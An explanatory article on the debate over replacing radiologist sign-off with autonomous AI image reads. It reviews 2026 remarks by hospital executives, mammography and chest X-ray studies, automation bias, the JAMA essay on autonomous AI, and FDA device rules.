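# Why hospitals keep a radiologist signing off on AI image reads

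## What it means for a radiologist to sign off on an AI read

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, mammograms (breast X-rays), ultrasounds, and cross-sectional CT and MRI scans. Software can now do parts of that work, and on some narrow tasks it matches or beats radiologists in tests. But in nearly all hospitals, a radiologist still has to look at the image and sign the report before it counts as a diagnosis.

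Some hospital executives want AI to read some scans without a radiologist. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel in New York that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided that hospitals took on the regulatory fight. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he was thinking of breast screening, where AI would do the first reads and radiologists would check only the scans it flagged as abnormal. He asked the other chief executives why they were not all pressing New York state to let AI read images "without a radiologist". One of them, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that the AI his hospitals use on mammograms was "actually better than human beings". Semafor's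 *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that remark to Katz, but the fuller account in Radiology Business attributes it to Lubarsky.

Radiologists responded quickly. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, said it was deeply disappointed and would welcome technology that strengthened doctors' judgment without replacing it. At a radiology meeting on 12 April, Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, called the remark neither realistic nor helpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. He objected partly because the technology is not ready and because replacing all his radiologists would barely change his system's budget.

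### One chest X-ray, from scanner to signature

When a man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, the doctor may order a chest X-ray. A technologist takes the image, which goes into the hospital's image archive and onto a worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist opens it, compares it with any earlier films, and dictates a report that describes the lungs, heart and bones and ends with a short conclusion, such as pneumonia in the right lower lobe. The emergency doctor may already have started treatment based on a preliminary reading, but the record has no final report until the radiologist signs.

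Sign-off is a licensed physician's review and authentication of an imaging report, and it makes the report that physician's own medical opinion. If a radiologist signs a report of pneumonia and the finding later turns out to be a tumour, the mistaken opinion is hers, whether she dictated every word or software wrote the whole draft.

AI can be used at almost any step in this sequence. *Navigating the AI revolution*, a review of automation in radiology, lists order entry, scheduling, and the choice of scanner and scan settings, which all happen before anyone looks at an image. The uses relevant to the radiologist's signature come later.

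The mildest use of AI is sorting the worklist. An algorithm checks each new film for signs of a problem, such as a collapsed lung, and moves the suspicious ones to the top. The radiologist reads the same films as before in a different order, so the main harm from an error is that a sick patient whose film the algorithm missed waits longer.

Other tools mark findings, for instance by drawing a box around a possible nodule. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most of them look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a hospital that wants broad coverage of a chest X-ray has to run many models side by side. Their separate answers still fall short of a reading of the film. The errors can also look strange to a physician. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages because of the bright streaks they leave in the image.

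Software can also draft the report, which shifts the radiologist's job from writing towards editing. Yale New Haven Health is deploying reporting tools from the vendor Rad AI across five hospital campuses and more than 16 outpatient centres, according to a company announcement in Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI, Yale New Haven Health System Collaborate on New Reporting System* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is still deciding how to treat generative AI, the kind that produces free text. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper that raises the idea of grading such devices by their clinical significance and autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). No device on the FDA's AI list used generative AI as of September, according to Mesko's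 *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

In the arrangements described so far, a radiologist reads every scan. In another, software reports the scans in which it finds nothing as normal, and radiologists read only the rest. Katz's plan for mammograms was of this kind. Radiologists would still read the scans the software flagged, but most screening mammograms are normal, so most women would get an AI-only read. If the software missed a cancer and cleared the scan, no radiologist would look at it. In the most automated arrangement, software would report every scan on its own, including abnormal ones.

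Assistive AI is software whose output a physician must review before it counts as a diagnosis. Autonomous AI is software whose output stands as the result without a physician reading the image. Sorting, marking and drafting are assistive uses, and they keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Clearing normal images and issuing reports without physician review are autonomous uses. The classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so even a crude program that can only answer yes or no is autonomous if nobody checks its answer. Mousa writes that the FDA sorts imaging software the same way and requires much more from makers of autonomous software.

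Radiologists who use AI as an aid vary in how much they rely on its output. According to a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, breast radiologists still characterise findings by their own judgment and use AI mainly as decision support.

### Two ways to be wrong

Lubarsky supported his confidence by telling the panel that, for women not at high risk, a negative result from the software is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Evaluating that figure requires two standard measures of a test, sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients it flags, and specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it clears.

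Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 57 of the 60 cancers and misses 3. It clears 8,946 of the 9,940 healthy women and wrongly flags the other 994. Radiologists would then read 1,051 scans, about one in 18 of which shows a cancer, and 8,949 women would get an all-clear. Three of those all-clears would be wrong, or about 3 in 10,000, which is Lubarsky's figure.

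If the software were much worse and missed half the cancers, 30 of its 8,976 all-clears would be wrong, or 33 in 10,000, and a negative result would still be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Clearing every woman without looking at her scan would be wrong 60 times in 10,000. A figure like Lubarsky's is reassuring mostly because the disease is rare, and without the cancer rate among his patients nobody can tell how much the software contributes. His software may well be very good, but showing that would take both its sensitivity and its specificity, because a maker can always raise sensitivity by letting the program flag more scans, which lowers specificity.

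The human standard that AI is compared with also varies by country. In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram, and Fortune (2024) gives accuracy as the reason for this double reading. American screening usually relies on one reader. If software takes over one radiologist's reads, a Swedish clinic still has a radiologist on every case, but a typical American clinic has none.

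### Devices, users and jobs

Mesko counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's AI list in September 2026. Radiology had 1,230 of them, or 76 per cent, and cardiovascular medicine was second with 154. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* summarises an analysis by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and a co-author, which found that the agency authorised an average of fewer than two such devices a year between 1995 and 2014, and 264 a year between 2023 and 2025.

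These counts track what companies may sell. GigHz (2026), the software company Golshani founded, points out that they do not measure clinical use, benefit to patients or the replacement of physicians, and the FDA does not claim that its list is complete. Authorisation does not usually rest on evidence that patients do better either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found only three whose studies looked at outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

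Figures for how many radiologists use AI are less certain. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a reply to Katz by a radiologist at Rad AI, says that roughly half of American radiologists use AI "in some capacity", which can mean one stroke detector running on a few scans a day. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of 48 per cent of radiologists. Adoption is higher where more products are available. Antonopoulos reports a large implementation study in which it reached 76 per cent among specialists in breast, chest and brain imaging. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 per cent of radiology models, according to Mousa, but those conditions account for a minority of the imaging that American radiologists do.

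AI tools that are allowed to work without a physician are rare. Mousa mentions only "a few" and names one, IDx-DR. It screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which is not radiology in the usual sense.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because computers would replace them within five years. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it did then, according to Semafor, and Knowable Magazine cites projections that their number will grow by another 26 per cent or more over three decades. Mousa reports that American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Mousa also reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high and that average pay had reached $520,000, over 48 per cent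 more than in 2015.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. Radiologists who work remotely, as many now do, may well spend far more of their time reading. She also points out that faster imaging has tended to lead to more imaging. When hospitals moved from film to digital files in the early 2000s, each radiologist could read more, and scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

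Still, the job figures are weak evidence about how well software reads images. As long as every report needs a radiologist's signature, demand for radiologists depends on the number of images, however well the software could read them alone. Hinton was wrong about employment, but Knowable Magazine credits him with correctly predicting that radiologists would soon have a machine beside them that matches or exceeds their performance. The vacancies do not contradict that prediction.

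### Three questions about one signature

Katz and his critics were partly arguing about different questions, namely whether a rule requires the signature, whether a hospital would keep it without a rule, and whether it makes reads safer. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A legislature can require a check that catches nothing, and a hospital can keep such a check because it fears lawsuits, or drop an effective one because it costs too much.

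Katz assumes that regulation is what holds hospitals back. Device law, medical licensing and payment rules do restrict them, but those rules may not be the binding constraint. Brunner replied that radiology labour accounts for less than 1 per cent of his system's $9.2 billion budget. Even with every rule gone and every radiologist replaced, Los Angeles County would save under $92 million a year, against a projected structural deficit of $1.2 billion. But that is one system, with largely fixed revenue, where savings can come only from costs. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital on tight margins, told Katz's panel that replacing radiologists with AI would be a game-changer for her. AuntMinnie also reports that Brunner doubted plaintiffs' attorneys would "roll over" and allow the rules to change. Even if the rules did change, a hospital would still face those attorneys when it had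 to explain a missed tumour on a scan that no physician had read.

Suhail and Lubarsky flatly disagree about how safe the software is, but neither addressed what a radiologist's check adds to it. Measuring that would require comparing AI alone with AI plus a radiologist, and such comparisons are surprisingly scarce. Most studies test the algorithm alone, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the subject. The first large trials, as Fortune describes them, compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so they measured what the software adds to the radiologist's work.

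In principle, a radiologist's check could catch many of the findings that an AI tool misses. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical case of a tool that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules where radiologists find 90 per cent. He argues that the radiologist will still catch some of the 5 per cent that the tool missed, because people and machines fail on different images. She would catch nine in ten of those if her misses were unrelated to the tool's, but hardly any if both miss the same faint nodules.

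The radiologist also has to disagree with the software when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this harder. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests watching for it by counting how often radiologists agree with a tool. Her example is a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool that is right 95 times in 100. That radiologist is signing off on at least four wrong results in every 100.

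## How accurate AI reads are, and what a radiologist's check adds

Katz's plan would have software alone read most mammograms. The largest studies of AI in breast screening give only indirect evidence about that approach, because radiologists still read every scan in those studies.

### Large studies in which radiologists read every scan

The strongest of them is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the high-scoring mammograms and one read the rest, so no woman's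 mammogram was read by AI alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. A higher detection rate can mislead, since some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

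That difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The researchers aimed only to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but a stronger claim than the statistics support. The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, which was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, or deaths from breast cancer.

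MASAI is strong evidence that software can replace the second radiologist on most scans, but it provides no evidence on whether software can replace the only radiologist who reads a scan in a typical American clinic.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Software from the Berlin company Vara tagged a little over half of the scans as normal. If a radiologist passed a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, an alert that the company calls a safety net showed the area in question and requested a second look.

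In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the scans tagged normal in it, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this only while they were collecting data, and had to abandon their original analysis and correct for the habit statistically. Their checks on the correction look careful, but Vara staff co-wrote the paper, and such checks cannot replace random assignment.

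In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists read them all anyway. They recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers, or about one cancer for every 7,700 scans. They recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found, compared with about six in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. The AI group's advantage in detection would have fallen from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent, and its recall rate would have been 15 per cent below the control group's. This is the closest either study comes to Katz's proposal, and the result supports it. But it is only a calculation, and an attentive reader may have caught more than the 20 cancers. Radiologists knew which scans were tagged normal and spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on untagged scans.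 In the control group, where they reported without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The counts are small and the groups were not random, so the gap is only weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less watchful.

### AI reading alone

ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, came closer to testing the software alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. The radiologists could not see the AI's result, and any scan the AI scored highly went to a consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. Because every woman had all three reads, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same scans. AI plus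 one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 per cent fewer recalls. Screening with AI as the only initial reader found 246 cancers, against 250 with two radiologists. Even in that comparison, radiologists at the conference decided whom to recall.

The best recent evidence on AI reading alone comes from Britain. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. They compared its results with the original readings and with every cancer found over the next 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1 per cent, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3 per cent, against 95.2 per cent for the reader.

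These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's, but the two studies count different cancers. The British figure includes cancers found up to three years later, many of which may not have been visible on the first scan. The same software's sensitivity is 91.3 per cent if only cancers found in the screening round itself are counted. Any claim that a system "finds 90 per cent of cancers" therefore depends heavily on which cancers are counted.

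The AI's lead over the first reader also held against the second reader and the final consensus. It flagged a quarter of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screening rounds. But the study was retrospective, so nobody acted on the AI's flags, and the research team included Google employees. The AI would also have raised more false alarms, recalling 6.5 per cent of the women where the first reader recalled 5.5 per cent.

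Other results are more modest. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one system that outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists across nine collections of test cases. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally. Results from the clinic deserve more weight because radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested.

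Accuracy may also have levelled off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer release gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45 per cent. Several programs from different makers have reached nearly the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data, and the study raises the possibility of a limit to accuracy. If there is one, many of the cancers still missed may barely show on the image, and a radiologist would struggle to find them too.

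Outside breast screening, the most developed use of AI alone is clearing normal chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found an average sensitivity of 97.8 per cent for software that sorted, on average, about 42 per cent of the films without a reader. It puts radiologists' sensitivity at 53.6 to 95.5 per cent, depending on their experience and the disease. The radiologists' figures come from different studies with different patients, so the comparison is loose. The share of films the software sorted ranged from 15 to nearly 100 per cent, largely because patients were much sicker in some studies than in others.

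Together, the mammography studies support the claim that good software reads about as well as one radiologist, and perhaps better. None of them tracked what happened to women whose results came from AI alone.

### New hospitals, other diseases and missing images

Kelly and colleagues also installed their system at two London screening services, where it ran silently beside the human readers. They had set its threshold, the score above which it flags a scan, on images from 2016, but the new images dated from 2023. In the first two weeks or so, the AI flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After the team reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, still well above the human rates.

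The whole range of the software's scores had shifted, but it still told cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Researchers measure that ability by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, and it was 0.98 in both phases. Newer scanners may partly explain the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer model from the manufacturer Hologic and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on an older one.

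A fault like this is easy to repair once someone notices it. The London team could notice it quickly because an excess of flags shows up within days, and the team had human recall rates to compare with the software's. If the scores had drifted the other way, the software would have cleared too many women, and the missed cancers would have emerged over months or years. A hospital that had already withdrawn its radiologists from those scans would have had no second reading with which to catch the error.

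*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, shows how much accuracy varies between settings. Its pooled AUC for AI alone is about 0.89, but the expected range for a new study is 0.73 to 0.96, and a test at the lower end would be poor. The review concludes that a screening programme must check the software on its own patients before using it, and that there is no evidence for replacing the radiologist. It also says that interval-cancer results are still awaited. MASAI has since reported some, but they don't change the conclusion about replacement.

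The mammography figures all concern one disease in one kind of image, and Mousa noted that most other radiology tools are just as narrow. A radiologist who opens a chest film to look for pneumonia may also notice a broken rib or a mass. Software can't detect findings outside its range, so only the radiologist can catch them.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, could in principle cover that whole range, but their test scores are hard to trust. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found that leading models would describe medical images that nobody had given them, including signs of disease. A model the researchers built ranked first on a standard chest X-ray question-and-answer test without seeing any X-rays, evidently by using patterns in the wording of the questions. Mammography software doesn't have this problem, because it receives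 an image and no question, but a hospital shouldn't accept a chatbot's benchmark score as proof that it can read medical images.

### When a check finds more disease

A radiologist who reviews an AI's output can change the result in two ways. She can catch a cancer that the software missed, or she can dismiss one that it correctly flagged. Let s be the software's sensitivity, o the share of its correct flags that she overrules, and c the share of its misses that she catches. The share of cancers that the two find together is then

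s(1 − o) + (1 − s)c

The first term represents the software's correct flags that the radiologist keeps, and the second represents the misses she catches. Their sum exceeds s only if (1 − s)c is greater than s × o, that is, if c is more than s/(1 − s) times o. For software with a sensitivity of 0.90, that multiple is 9, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the correct flags has to catch more than 45 per cent of the misses to improve on the software's sensitivity. The multiple is 4 at a sensitivity of 0.80 and 99 at 0.99. It rises because more sensitive software leaves her more correct flags to dismiss wrongly and fewer misses to catch.

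A radiologist's check removes the false alarms she dismisses, but adds new ones when she recalls healthy women whom the software had cleared. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 women are screened, 600 of them have cancer, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The radiologist overrules 5 per cent of its correct flags, catches 30 per cent of its misses, dismisses 70 per cent of its false alarms, and wrongly recalls 1 per cent of the healthy women it had cleared. The last column of the table follows Katz's plan.

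| | AI alone | Radiologist reads every scan | Radiologist reads only flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans she reads | 0 | 100,000 | 10,480 |
| Cancers found, of 600 | 540 | 531 | 513 |
| Healthy women recalled | 9,940 | 3,877 | 2,982 |

In this example, the radiologist's check results in nine fewer cancers found and about 6,000 fewer healthy women recalled. Most screening programmes would probably consider AI alone unworkable with that many false alarms, so they would want the radiologist even though she lowers detection. If she caught 60 per cent of the cancers the AI missed, the two together would find 549 cancers, and her check would increase detection as well as reduce false alarms.

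Under Katz's plan c is zero, so the radiologist's check can only lower detection. The check does remove false alarms, but a hospital could also remove some of them by raising the software's threshold. A fair test of the radiologist would set AI alone to the same false-alarm rate as AI plus radiologist, then compare how many cancers each detects.

A hospital can also set o to zero by letting the radiologist add findings but never remove the software's. Her check then cannot lower detection, but every false alarm from the software stands. ScreenTrustCAD used a softer version of this rule, sending a scan to a conference if any reader flagged it. Even without a written rule, a radiologist may be reluctant to remove flags because she fears having to explain to a jury why she overruled a correct one.

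By a rough estimate from Kelly and colleagues' counts, the software flagged about 1,082 of the 2,001 cancers in their data and missed about 919. The NHS readers, who never saw its output, caught roughly 76 of those 919, or 8 per cent. Their check would increase the number of cancers found if they added those 76 and overruled fewer than 7 per cent of the software's correct flags. Reading without the software, they had missed 26 per cent of the cancers it flagged. The value of their check would therefore depend mostly on how often a flag changed their minds, which a study of old scans cannot measure.

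In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts, each about a scan they had just judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. They rejected the other 1,156. Some of these will have been cancers and many will have been false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues left the number of each to later follow-up, so even this very large study doesn't give a value for o.

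### How doctors respond to a machine's advice

Before current AI tools, radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. It reached American clinics in the late 1990s and spread widely. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) found that specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent at the clinics that adopted it and that biopsies rose by about a fifth. Any gain in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from chance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms and found a sensitivity of 85.3 per cent with the software and 87.3 per cent without it.

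Given that history, the results of MASAI and PRAIM were not certain in advance. The newer programs are far more accurate, and their designers also seem to have learned when to show an alert. PRAIM's alert appeared only after the radiologist had made her own judgment, so she had less chance to rely on the program.

Radiologists who rely on an AI's read may repeat its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these grades wrong. When the suggested grade was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time, and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and about 45 per cent respectively.

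If the AI's suggestions are right nine times in ten, applying the formula to the experienced readers' scores gives them the correct grade about 78 per cent of the time. They would have been right 90 per cent of the time if they had copied the AI. The 78 per cent figure doesn't predict accuracy in a clinic, because the experiment used planted errors and grades finer than the choice between recall and all-clear. But it does show how the same reader can lose accuracy both by following many of the wrong suggestions and by departing from some of the right ones.

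Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that the second of these losses was the larger problem. They gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the predictions did not. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own impression, and when the two agreed, they treated them as independent evidence although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital would usually do best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

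Dratsch's readers trusted the AI too much and Agarwal's trusted it too little. Both results can hold, because the experiments differed in the task and in what the readers saw, and the same person can defer where she has no firm view and resist where she has one. In the formula, over-trust lowers c and under-trust raises o, and either can make the check fail. Training may not be enough to fix this, since Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors taught about AI's weaknesses were still misled by its bad advice.

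Doctors may also gradually lose the skill that the check relies on. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After AI became routine at their clinics, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma without its help fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Because the study compared results before and after AI was introduced, a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, and this evidence does not show the same effect in radiologists. A randomised trial in the same review found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent while it was in use. The two results are compatible, since doctors may find more adenomas with AI and still, over the years, become worse at noticing what it misses.

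### The JAMA essay and the American Medical Association's reply

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone at a task, it also outperforms doctors working with AI, so keeping a human in the loop makes care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote the essay with his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler and with Neal and Vinod Khosla. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030.

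Their main evidence, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with written cases in which doctors scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

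Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who corrects it is making an error. The formula's multiple of o expresses the same point, and the arithmetic is right if doctors keep overruling the AI at the same rate. But a radiologist who learns that her software is nearly always right may overrule it less. If o falls quickly enough, the check does not harm detection, though by then it may do little good.

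The essay has a more basic limit for radiology, because reading images is not among the five tasks on which it says AI rivals or beats doctors. Those tasks are taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. The essay also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes on medical AI, called the claim unproven for that reason. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that doing a task better does not necessarily improve patients' health, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

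Three of the essay's four authors work or invest in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI-based primary care company. His father Vinod invests in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic. These interests are a good reason to read the essay's forecasts sceptically, but not to doubt the meta-analysis, which other people carried out.

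The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, has its own interest in the answer. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and he doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. On LinkedIn he wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks". In the same week the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which says that physicians' core responsibilities endure as the technology changes.

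This is a reasonable defence of the family doctor but a weak one of the radiologist who reads screening mammograms. She usually works from images, without meeting the woman, and makes one decision about each scan. If any part of medicine is a task in Whyte's sense, reading these scans is. His reply does not settle whether her check improves that decision. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back tests of AI in real clinics.

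## Device, licensing and payment rules that call for a physician

The American requirement for a radiologist's signature comes from several rules that bind different parties, and no single law requires one on every imaging report. Device law limits the uses for which a company may market its software. Mammography law and hospital rules cover who interprets an image, state law decides who may practise medicine, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets conditions for payment. Some of these rules prohibit an AI-only read, while others only make it expensive.

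### What software makers may sell

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, which states what the device does and who uses it. Software that looks for disease on an image usually falls under one of four definitions in federal regulations, all of which include a clinician (see eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* and the rules beside it). Triage software, which sorts the worklist, "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Software that marks suspicious areas is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Software that rates how suspicious a lesion looks and software that both finds and rates lesions leave the diagnosis to the clinical user. None of the four definitions covers Katz's plan, under which software would take normal mammograms out of the queue.

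New products follow the same pattern. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June, 59 of them in radiology. The listed breast cancer programs from Lunit, Savelife.ai and DeepHealth all give their output to a radiologist.

The FDA also assumes that a clinician will read the images when it sets its evidence requirements. For the three types of software that detect or characterise disease, the maker must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it, usually through a multi-reader, multi-case study in which a group of clinicians reads the same images both ways. The maker must also test the software alone. For triage software, the maker must show effective triage, for instance that clinicians get to urgent scans sooner. These rules don't require anyone to show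 that clinicians using the software perform better than the software alone, which is the comparison that bears on sign-off. A company that has run both the reader study and the standalone test may already have much of the data for it.

An autonomous product needs a different application. Most makers use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A program that replaces the reader has a different intended use from one that helps her, so its maker can't rely on assistive products as precedents and would need the De Novo route, for new types of device, or full premarket approval. The evidence would also have to show that the program's own output is accurate enough to act on, rather than that it improves a reader's performance.

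LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), an autonomous product, reached the market through the De Novo route, but that route can be slow. Innolitics counted two De Novo authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, which took 328 and 485 days, while the median for ordinary 510(k) applications was 170.5 days. Neither new product was autonomous. The FDA specified that one of them, which classifies brain scans of people with symptoms of Parkinson's disease, can only supplement a clinical assessment.

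Device law neither forbids AI-only reads nor directly orders a hospital to obtain a physician's signature, but a company has to apply for AI-only use and pay for the evidence. The FDA regulates what companies market and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states, so a physician may use a device outside its stated purpose if she judges it right for her patient. That freedom is of little help to a hospital that wants no physician involved. The hospital would be using assistive software against its labelling, with no doctor's judgment to justify the choice, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the label as evidence.

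### The petition to exempt some radiology AI

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt the four assistive types from 510(k) review. To qualify, a maker would have needed an earlier clearance for a similar device, a plan for monitoring the new one after sale, and training for the clinics that bought it. By law, such a petition takes effect automatically if the FDA does not respond within 180 days, according to PRIA's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025). The FDA denied the request on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

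The petition would have left the radiologist in place. It kept the existing definitions and proposed that companies supply exempted software only to sites whose users could interpret the images without it. Its case for lighter review relied on the claim that licensed radiologists readily detect changes in the software that could affect safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing.

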